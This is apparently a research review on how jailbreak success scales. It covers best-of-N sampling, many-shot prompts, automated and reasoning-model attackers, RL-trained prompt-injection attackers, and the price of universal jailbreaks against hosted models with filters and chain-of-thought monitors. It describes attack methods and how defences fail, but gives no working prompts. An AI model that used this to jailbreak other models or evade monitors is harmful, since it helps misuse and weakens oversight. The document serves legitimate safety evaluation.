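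Hughes and colleagues describe *b* as similar across many models and the level as varying a lot, but the differences in *b* still matter. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost the same *a*, yet GPT-4o takes more than twice as many attempts to reach 50% because its *b* is lower. The larger models in the table didn't consistently take more attempts. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro took more than their smaller counterparts, but Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic's larger tier, took fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is from a newer generation. Training may also differ within each pair, and the developers don't publish the models' sizes.

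Attackers can also steepen the curve by varying the request instead of repeating it unchanged. Adding many-shot examples to each attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the number of attempts needed for 74% success from about 6,000 to 274, which more than cancels the effect of doubling *a*. After 10,000 attempts, Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama model trained with the Circuit Breakers defence, compared with 94% against one trained without it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack later defeated the same defence on every request.

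Because the curve is regular, a short test can predict the result of a longer one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The failure rate then follows a power law whose exponent is one of the distribution's two parameters. If an attack has failed on 40% of requests after 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.3, the failure rate after 1,000 is 40% × 10^(−0.3), or about 20%. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. Like He and colleagues, they found that the ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random variation was less successful than a more sophisticated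 attack at first but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

### What training changes in many-shot attacks

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. With eight examples in the prompt, the attack worked on about 1% or less of requests in each of four categories of harm. With 205 examples, it worked on 39% to 73%, depending on the category. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example, and the success rate was still rising at that length. In a separate test on HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests with 128 examples, while PAIR, the best earlier attack, succeeded on 2%.

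Their formula looks like the one for best-of-N but measures something else:

−log(probability of the harmful answer) = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *K*

*n* is the number of examples in a single prompt, and the left side is an average over many requests. A higher value is safer, and adding examples can't bring it below *K*. For a yes-or-no question, the value converts directly into a chance of success, with 0.69 meaning 50%. For a long answer, it is a sum over every token of one particular text, so it can be in the hundreds even when the model would readily write a different harmful answer. The formula therefore shows how fast the value falls as examples are added, but it doesn't give a success rate.

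To test whether more of the usual training would solve the problem, Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary SFT and RL. They found that *a* rose while *b* did not fall. They then trained against the attack itself. The SFT data paired prompts of up to ten examples with harmless answers, and training ran for about a billion tokens. In the RL version, run on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, the reward penalised harmful answers to such prompts. When they tested with up to 30 examples, *a* had risen again, but *b* and *K* were largely unchanged.

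The plots support this, with limits. Anil and colleagues don't print the exponents or their margins of error, and most of these curves cover only 1 to about 30 examples, so a small change in *b* would be hard to see. The result also depends on the choice of formula. They report in an appendix that a version with an extra parameter fits better when there are few examples, and *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives an alternative from Bayes' theorem to model how post-training affects what a model learns from examples.

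Although only the level changed, even a small rise can greatly increase the number of examples an attacker needs, because the curves are so flat. If it takes 32 times as many examples to lower the value by 5%, an attacker needs about 32 times as many to undo a 5% rise from training. The level never doubled in these runs, and during ordinary RL the plotted values for deceptive requests all lie between roughly 510 and 570.

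Unlike best-of-N, this attack has a hard limit, because the prompt has to fit in the model's context window. A prompt with ten times as many examples as the longest one tested would take about 700,000 tokens. If input costs $3 per million tokens, the price of a prompt would rise from 21 cents to $2.10. That is too little to deter most attackers, but many models couldn't accept a prompt that long. Anil and colleagues concede that a higher level might be enough for models with a limited window. But they argue that windows keep growing, with some already at 10 million tokens, and that combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers the level again.

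Placing a written warning before and after the prompt, which involves no training, worked better than any of the training runs. It cut the attack's success rate on deceptive requests from 61% to 2%, even with 205 examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues didn't test how the warning affects ordinary use.

### Larger models learn faster from the examples

Anil and colleagues also attacked five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with RL. The larger models had higher exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. The attack relies on learning from examples in the prompt, a general ability that tends to improve with size. Cutting the value to a tenth takes about 2,150 examples with an exponent of 0.3, but only about 320 with an exponent of 0.4.

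Those exponents are invented, because the paper labels the sizes from "tiny" to "huge" and gives no fitted values. The pattern also doesn't hold on every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent at every size fitted the results on two ordinary benchmarks, one of truthfulness and one of mathematics, but not on a set of questions about psychopathic traits, which is closer to a jailbreak. So the evidence that larger models learn faster from harmful examples comes from one developer's models and a few datasets.

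The many-shot result doesn't contradict the best-of-N results for OpenAI's and Google's models, where each company's larger model took more attempts to jailbreak. Many-shot prompts exploit an ability that grows with model size, while best-of-N tries random variations of a prompt until one happens to work. Greater size could well make the first attack easier and the second harder.

### A training method that flattened the curve

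A year later, a co-author of the paper helped to revise its result on training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, which included many-shot attacks followed by good answers, as well as ordinary harmless exchanges. When given 48 examples of insults, the model answered inappropriately at least 96% of the time before training and at most 3% afterwards. On a set of harmful questions, the rate fell from about 45% to 2%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

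When a filter forced the attacker to use an unfamiliar dialogue format, the slope changed as well as the level. On one set of harmful questions, the slope went from −0.022 to −0.013. On three others, it went from slightly negative to slightly positive, so extra examples no longer made the bad answer more likely.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training carried over better because it included attacks in several formats. The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Theirs contained up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and the tests stopped at 48. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. A curve that is flat at the prompt lengths used in training may start to fall at longer ones, and Llama's window of 8,192 tokens was too short to test this. On the set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and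 Panickssery project that jailbreaks would start at around 256 examples, which would take four times the length of that window. A jailbreak on that set would therefore need more examples than before the training but should still be possible. On the other sets, the data don't indicate any number of examples that would work.

### Polynomial or exponential success

Two 2026 studies return to repeated sampling and ask whether the power law lasts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general formula for large *n*:

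failure ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*b*) × e^(−*μn*)

The new constant *μ* depends on the safest requests. If some requests have almost no chance of producing a harmful answer, *μ* is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some chance *p* per sample, *μ* is −log(1 − *p*), and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 1, the power law alone leaves 13% of requests unbroken after 1,000 samples. If *p* is 1%, the exponential factor cuts that to about 0.0005%.

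Halder and colleagues sampled answers from Llama and OLMo models with and without a string produced by an attack such as GCG. Without the string, success followed the power law. With it, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent towards the exponential, while the curve for a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's alignment. One gradient search can therefore make every later sample far more likely to succeed against a weak model. The two models differ in size, training and developer, so the comparison can't show which of these protected the stronger one.

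*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the bend. Once *n* is large enough to break the hardest request in a test set, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average failure rate falls exponentially even if the wider population of requests follows some other law. When Biroli took random subsets of a 400-request test set, the bend came earlier in the smaller subsets, as this explanation implies. Halder and colleagues' mathematics still holds, but a few hundred requests can't show whether a minimum chance exists for harmful requests in general.

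Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In these tests the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, whereas a power law needs it to stay constant. It would rise like this if the logarithm of *p* followed a bell curve across requests, because extremely safe requests would then be rarer than a power law requires. A model fitted to 100 variations per request predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The older data contain hints of the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable, and GPT-4o's curve bent downwards. If Biroli is right, the very large numbers in the 90% column above are overestimates, and attackers need fewer attempts than the power law implies.

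### Before and after fine-tuning, at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Biroli's model gives each request a barrier, the negative logarithm of its average chance of success per attempt. The mean barrier measures overall resistance, and the spread measures how much requests differ. A request with barrier *E* takes about e^*E* attempts on average to succeed, and the last three columns apply this formula to the published values. "Easy" and "hard" requests have barriers two standard deviations below and above the mean.

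| Qwen2.5 model | Mean barrier | Spread | Attempts, easy request | Attempts, typical request | Attempts, hard request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3B Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| 7B Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 2 | 81 | 2,750 |

After post-training, a typical request to the 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 times as many attempts, and the spread across requests grew more than fivefold. This revises the idea that training changes only the level, at least for repeated sampling, because a wider spread means a lower exponent under Biroli's formula. The formula gives an exponent at 100 attempts of about 0.5 for the 7B Instruct model and 2.4 for the 3B one, so extra attempts help an attacker much less against the larger model. However, the easiest requests take fewer attempts on the larger model than on the smaller one, so an attacker who would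 settle for any of several harmful answers might prefer to attack the larger model.

The comparison between model sizes is weaker evidence than the comparison with the base model. Biroli made most of the variations by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, and tuned the amount of noise separately for each model so that the typical success rate fell between 1% and 5%. The two Instruct models' rates, 4.6% and 1.2%, are both in that range, so the difference between them could come from the tuning. The base model's rate, nearly 50%, is far outside the range.

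The judge was also lenient. People checked a sample of the 3B model's answers that the judge had flagged as jailbreaks and found only 14% of them harmful. Of the full set of answers, a stricter judge flagged 0.3%, compared with the original judge's 4.4%. At that rate, an attacker would need more than ten times as many attempts. The stricter judge did not change Biroli's finding that the exponent drifts, but the attempt counts in the table are far too low for an attacker who needs a harmful answer.

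## Stronger attackers against stronger targets

Best-of-N takes no skill, but the success of a refinement attack depends on how well the attacking model rewrites prompts. Most comparisons of model size keep the attacking model fixed and vary only the target. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets, and found that success depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. If so, a larger model can lose its advantage as attackers get better models.

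Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 HarmBench requests. The study used four attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, as in PAIR. It measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. With only 50 requests, a single pairing's success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the evidence is the pattern across hundreds of pairings. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), had more than 500 pairings and called the pattern a law. The later title calls it a trend, which suits the evidence better.

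### The capability gap

Differences between percentages can mislead, because going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 70% has 0.85 and a score of 90% has 2.20. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, so it is negative when the target is more capable. They convert the attack's success rate in the same way and fit a separate line for each target:

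logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* sets how quickly success rises as the attacker gets better. The intercept *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. On the ordinary percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve.

The paper's text gives a median intercept of −0.79, but the values it lists for individual targets have a median of about +1.2. Both numbers can be right if −0.79 is really the gap at which an attack succeeds half the time. That gap equals −*b*/*k*, so the typical slope would be about 1.5. This table applies a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 1.2 to round exam scores.

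| Success rate within 25 attempts | Target scores 50% | Target scores 70% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 50% | 77% | 48% | 11% |
| Attacker scores 70% | 92% | 77% | 30% |
| Attacker scores 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |

The success rate falls along each row as the target becomes more capable, and rises down each column as the attacker does. The rate stays at 77% along the diagonal, so the formula predicts that neither side gains a lasting advantage if attackers and targets improve at the same pace.

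If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, the middle column would imply roughly 39 attempts per success for the weakest attacker, 18 for the middle one and 8 for the strongest. The saving in computation could be much smaller if the stronger attacker uses more computation per attempt. In the round numbers used earlier for a refinement attack, a helper model ten times as large raises the computation per attempt from 52 to 196 TFLOPs. Eight attempts would then use about 1,600 TFLOPs, compared with about 2,000 for 39 attempts with the smaller helper.

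Each target's line also contains less information about the target's defences than it may seem to. A single target has a single exam score, so only the attacker's score varies along the line. Writing *A* and *T* for the two logits,

*k* × (*A* − *T*) + *b* = *k* × *A* + (*b* − *k* × *T*)

and the target's capability only shifts the line up or down. The individual lines therefore show that better attackers succeed more often. Evidence that more capable targets resist better has to come from comparing targets with one another, and those differ in training too.

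Panfilov and colleagues also tested the relationship on models from families not used in the fit. This helps check that the formula describes more than a few developers' models, but it can't show whether the relationship holds for targets more capable than any that exist.

### What makes a model a good attacker

Average attack success across the targets rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the correlation as above 0.84 in one place and above 0.88 in another. Scores on the social-science questions predicted attack success better than scores in science, technology and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and limit their models' ability to persuade and manipulate. That is a reasonable precaution, but the difference between subjects is weak evidence that persuasion explains the attackers' success, because models that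 do well in one subject usually do well in the others.

Size predicts the outcome of an attack less closely than exam scores do. Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, ran more than 6,000 conversations between attacking and target models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, using tasks from JailbreakBench. Three judge models scored the harm in each conversation. Average harm correlated at 0.51 with the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A larger attacker and a smaller target both raise that ratio, and the correlation doesn't separate their effects. But average harm varied more between attackers (variance 0.18) than between targets (0.10), which suggests that the choice of attacker mattered more.

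Attacking models also caused less harm the more often they refused to take part (rank correlation −0.93). A capable model with strong safety training can therefore be a poor attacker, but targets lose this protection when someone uses a capable model that doesn't refuse.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, found even larger differences between attackers. They gave four reasoning models harmful requests and general instructions on persuasion, then let each model hold conversations of up to ten turns with nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 obtained an answer with the highest harm score for 90% of the 70 requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. These figures seem to count a request if any of the nine targets gave such an answer, so they overstate the chance of jailbreaking a particular target.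 The paper's headline success rate of 97% also overstates that chance, because it combines all 36 attacker-target pairs.

Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, so its poor result had little to do with size. It often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes mixed up the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Grok 3 Mini did far better despite being the small model of its generation, so a good attacker doesn't have to be expensive.

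Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning is essential to the attack. As a control, they used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, which doesn't reason before answering, and only 4 of its targets' 900 replies got the highest harm score. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Qwen3, which does reason, had an average harm score of 0.55 on the full set of requests, while the control averaged 0.89 on a random subset.

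Training can also raise attack skill directly. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an attacker, while a varied group of other models trained to resist it. The researchers concentrated on planted instructions, known as prompt injection. On ten data-theft tasks, the trained attacker and the original GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but only the trained attacker kept making progress on the harder ones. The training also included ordinary tasks to preserve the model's general abilities, so exam scores would probably reflect little of this difference in attack skill.

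GPT-Red's training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which few attackers could afford. But more of them could train an attack model on a smaller scale. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a method that made Qwen3-8B, an open model, better at attacking several targets, even when given harmful goals that weren't in its training.

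### The early Llama models

More capable targets resisted better in Panfilov and colleagues' tests. Attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The fit has an R² of 0.83, so it accounts for 83% of the variation, but this excludes four early Llama models that resisted far better than expected for their capability. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning.

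Llama 2 7B has an intercept of −4.15, so an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 1.6% of requests. Vicuna 7B has about the same size and exam score, but its intercept is 0.16, so an equally capable attacker would succeed on 54%. Vicuna is a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, so the main difference between the two is their post-training. At the typical slope of 1.5, a target would have to improve from 20% to about 82% on MMLU-Pro to gain as much protection from capability alone.

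Leaving the four models out makes the capability trend look cleaner than it should. Capability and safety training usually rise together. The early Llama models are among the few exceptions, and their resistance tracked their safety training rather than their capability. The R² of 0.83 therefore shows that capability predicts resistance well among models with safety training typical of their time, but not that capability causes the resistance.

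Later Llama releases were more capable but didn't keep the advantage. Xiu and colleagues' gradient attack also took far fewer rounds on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 2. Heavy safety tuning may have made the early models refuse too many harmless requests, which would have given Meta a reason to relax it. A developer's newer models can therefore be easier to jailbreak than its older ones, even when they are more capable.

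But the decline isn't uniform. In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B's answers received the highest harm rating for 33% of requests, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3, a newer and generally more capable model, but only 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Llama 2's tuning protected it well against rewritten prompts but failed when Chouldechova and colleagues simply kept asking.

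### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues predict from the trend among targets that attackers whose capability is fixed, such as human testers, may become ineffective as models overtake them. With the typical slope and intercept, a tester whose ability corresponds to 90% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on 77% of requests against a target that also scores 90%. The rate would be 52% against a target that scores 95%, and 8% against one that scores 99%. Most of the fall comes in the last few points of the exam, where a handful of questions with wrong answer keys could considerably change a model's logit, and therefore the predicted success rate.

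It also uses a single score for two different abilities. A person who has spent years jailbreaking language models may know little chemistry or law, and a target that has learned more chemistry isn't necessarily harder to mislead. The differences between Qwen3 and Grok 3 Mini, and between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, show how poorly size or general ability can predict attack skill. The difference between Llama 2 and Vicuna shows the same for defence.

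Some evidence is consistent with the forecast. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, replaced the human contestants' attacks with ones written by their models, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack without seeing how the target responded. It did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

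They also ran the contestants' original attacks against GPT-5.6, a newer model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. All of them failed, though the grading wrongly marked one as a success. But people had written those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them, so this doesn't test how well people can attack GPT-5.6. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, people who could adapt their attacks did better as a group than the automated search. Automated attackers have overtaken people in at least one setting, but that doesn't mean people have become ineffective.

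Even if unaided testers became ineffective, attacks might not take more effort, because a person can use a newer model to attack. The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study needed only one set of written instructions and no human help during the conversation. The forecast is more relevant to developers who rely on human testers to find weaknesses, since their tests could start to miss attacks that a model would find. The hours that experts spend breaking a deployed system are better evidence than an exam score of how much effort an attack takes.

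### Weakening protection over time

The models and methods available for attacking a saved model improve after its release, so jailbreaking it can later take less effort even though the model hasn't changed. In the table, a target that scores 70% stays in the middle column while its attackers move down the rows as they improve.

Wallace and colleagues observed part of this effect when they replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against versions of GPT that it hadn't trained against. The attacks succeeded much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often. The older models had no defence prepared against methods that appeared after their release.

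A developer can use a stronger attacker too, but only to improve a model that is still in training. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each newer target and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so it was probably close to GPT-5.6 in general capability, and training on GPT-Red's attacks more likely explains the low rate. GPT-5.6 was less well protected against strong attacks and whole types of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the time. GPT-Red also had less training on ordinary jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so the 4% figure may not apply to harmful requests.

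Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for the wider danger that each generation of more capable models can help attackers break earlier ones. Their experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure a trend, because it compared a few models from roughly the same period. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, reaches a similar conclusion from transfer tests and warns that weaker models face a higher risk once attackers can access advanced ones. *Claudini* (2026) demonstrates that AI agents can now improve the attack algorithms too.

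None of this shows how fast the cost falls. To measure that, researchers would have to attack the same saved models every year with the best attacker available at the time, and record how much money or computation each success took. Llama 2 would be a good candidate, because its resistance came mainly from training and there are many older results to compare against.

The decline matters most for open models, because a company that hosts its model can replace it or add protection around it. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if the conversation had moved towards something harmful. In a test on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages got an answer with the highest harm score, though the test didn't measure how many harmless requests the targets refused. Somebody who has downloaded an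 open model can leave out such an instruction, and the developer can't take the weights back.

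## What it costs to break deployed frontier models

A company that hosts its own model can add filters and monitoring, so an attacker on ChatGPT or Claude has to get past those as well as the model's refusals. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups the defences into two levels. At the model level, developers filter the pretraining data and train the model to refuse. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control who gets access. The effort needed to jailbreak a finished product depends on both levels, so it is hard to attribute that effort to alignment training or model size.

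### 1,500 attacks on four products

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums, into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester picked the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 in each.

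Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

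| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert needed far fewer tries than random search. On Grok 4.5, random search had to try about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak, while 77% of the expert's choices worked. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search needed about 56 tries and the expert about two. The dollar figures cover only the random search, not the work of building the toolkit.

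An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The graders didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a correct answer could cost more than these prices.

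### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the total spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. For Grok 4.5, that implies a total of about $3,650 for 1,000 combinations. The search tried each combination on at least 40 requests, so each try cost at most about nine cents. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

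This calculation gives no answer for a model on which the search found nothing. Timm and colleagues therefore also describe a hypothetical attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal one. The attacker screens each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on a total of 103. That number is large enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%. The expected cost is then

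price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × correction for near-duplicates

Depending on the domain, this comes to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay 5 to 11 times as much.

Grok's weakest domain depends on the method. Cyber is the cheapest to break by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four for the hypothetical attacker, at $206. The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of this difference, since it raises the cost when the successful combinations share most of their techniques. That correction is questionable, because an attacker who draws at random from the pool finds a working combination equally fast whether or not the successes are similar. Similarity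 matters more if the developer blocks a shared technique.

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate a lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the success rate is 3/*n*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is about 5%. After 1,000 failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal. An attacker should then expect to try at least 333 combinations, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $14,200 or more.

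The $14,200 figure looks too high for the attacker they describe, who first screens each combination with eight attempts. It works out at about $43 per combination, or more than $5 per screening attempt, compared with nine cents on Grok 4.5. Spread over 103 attempts, it would be a more plausible 41 cents each. The bound also stays between $13,900 and $14,200 whether the attacker screens on no requests or on 30, and it is the same for all four models in biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price. This suggests that the $14,200 is for an attacker who runs the full test on every combination. With screening, the formula would give about $1,100, a thirteenth as much.

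The models would rank the same at $1,100, but the gap between them would be less certain. FAR.AI gets its more than hundredfold variation in price by comparing $58 from one method with $14,200 from the other. For the same hypothetical attacker, a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 5 to 11 times as much as one of Grok 4.5, and possibly far more, since $1,100 is only a lower bound.

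### Attacks that adapt to the target

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses or use its internals, such as GCG. They explain that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost too much to run on so many requests. The prices for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too high, since an adaptive attack might find a jailbreak for less. The lower bound for the other two models applies only to random search with this toolkit, so another method might break them for less.

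Cisco's results suggest that this omission could matter a great deal. In tests of 15 hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.2% of the time against single prompts and 11.2% against attacks over several turns. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models failed less often against the longer attacks. A ranking based on fixed attacks may therefore not hold for adaptive ones.

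In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, estimates in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Newer versions of Grok and DeepSeek

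Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5, which allows a simple check of whether a newer model is harder to jailbreak. Of the expert's 500 combinations, ten were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, compared with none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

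The improvement in biology may not come from the model itself. When Timm and colleagues sent Grok 4.5 plain biological requests, the interface run by its developer, SpaceXAI, blocked about 82% of them before the model wrote anything. If SpaceXAI added or tightened a filter between versions, the jailbreaks could have disappeared without any change in the model's training. The block rate for Grok 4.3 would help settle this, but they report block rates only for the four newest models.

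Later versions of Grok may be much safer. On a security index run by the company F5, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July 2026, the lowest of the latest flagship models (F5 Labs, 2026). Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom in the August update (F5 Labs, 2026). A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31. Scores from different months may not be fully comparable, but Claude Sonnet 5 moved by only about five points between the July and later rankings. Grok's 77-point rise in a few months more likely reflects deliberate work on safeguards than growth in model size.

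DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, shows that a new version can add little protection against jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked without modification, so an attacker who had it didn't need to search for a new one. The model is nevertheless capable. The UK AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

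### Filters, monitors and refusals

Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's interface blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. This table averages results across their two sets of requests, one with an openly harmful purpose and one asking for dangerous technical details. The dollar figures are for the attacker who screens combinations.

| Domain | Fable 5: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
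|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | none found | 82% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

The search found no universal jailbreak in the nine cases where the interface blocked more than 80% of plain requests. In eight of the other eleven cases, it found at least one. Gemini and Grok were therefore well protected in biology, where their filters were most active, and poorly protected elsewhere. Model size can't explain this difference between domains within the same product, but training could if the developers also trained the model more to refuse biological requests.

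Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request, so the baseline test doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused any of them. This evidence therefore doesn't show that alignment training accounts for the model's result under attack. A filter this strict also affects legitimate users. Gleave describes asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being switched to a different Claude model because the system treated it as a biology question.

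GPT-5.6 Sol is the most interesting case for judging the value of training. Its interface blocked few plain requests about chemicals, explosives or nuclear material, yet the search found no universal jailbreak in those domains. This may be due to refusal training or to monitors that check the model's reasoning or answer, which the table doesn't include. To tell which, researchers would need to run the same 1,500 combinations with each filter and monitor switched off in turn, which only the developers can arrange for hosted models.

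Even without a jailbreak, some models gave harmful answers to a few requests, though this is far from a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear material, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 1 of the 36 about cyberattacks.

Cisco found that with reasoning turned on, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often, but most of the open Qwen3 models became less safe.

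Monitors can also use the model's reasoning. If Gleave could have only one defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole exchange, and he would require the model to reason before answering. He finds that a jailbroken model usually still mentions the harmful plan in its chain of thought, where the monitor can detect it. His second choice is to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which could improve its decisions and make the reasoning easier to monitor. He warns that extra layers add less protection if they rely on the same signals, as monitors that read the model's internal activations may.

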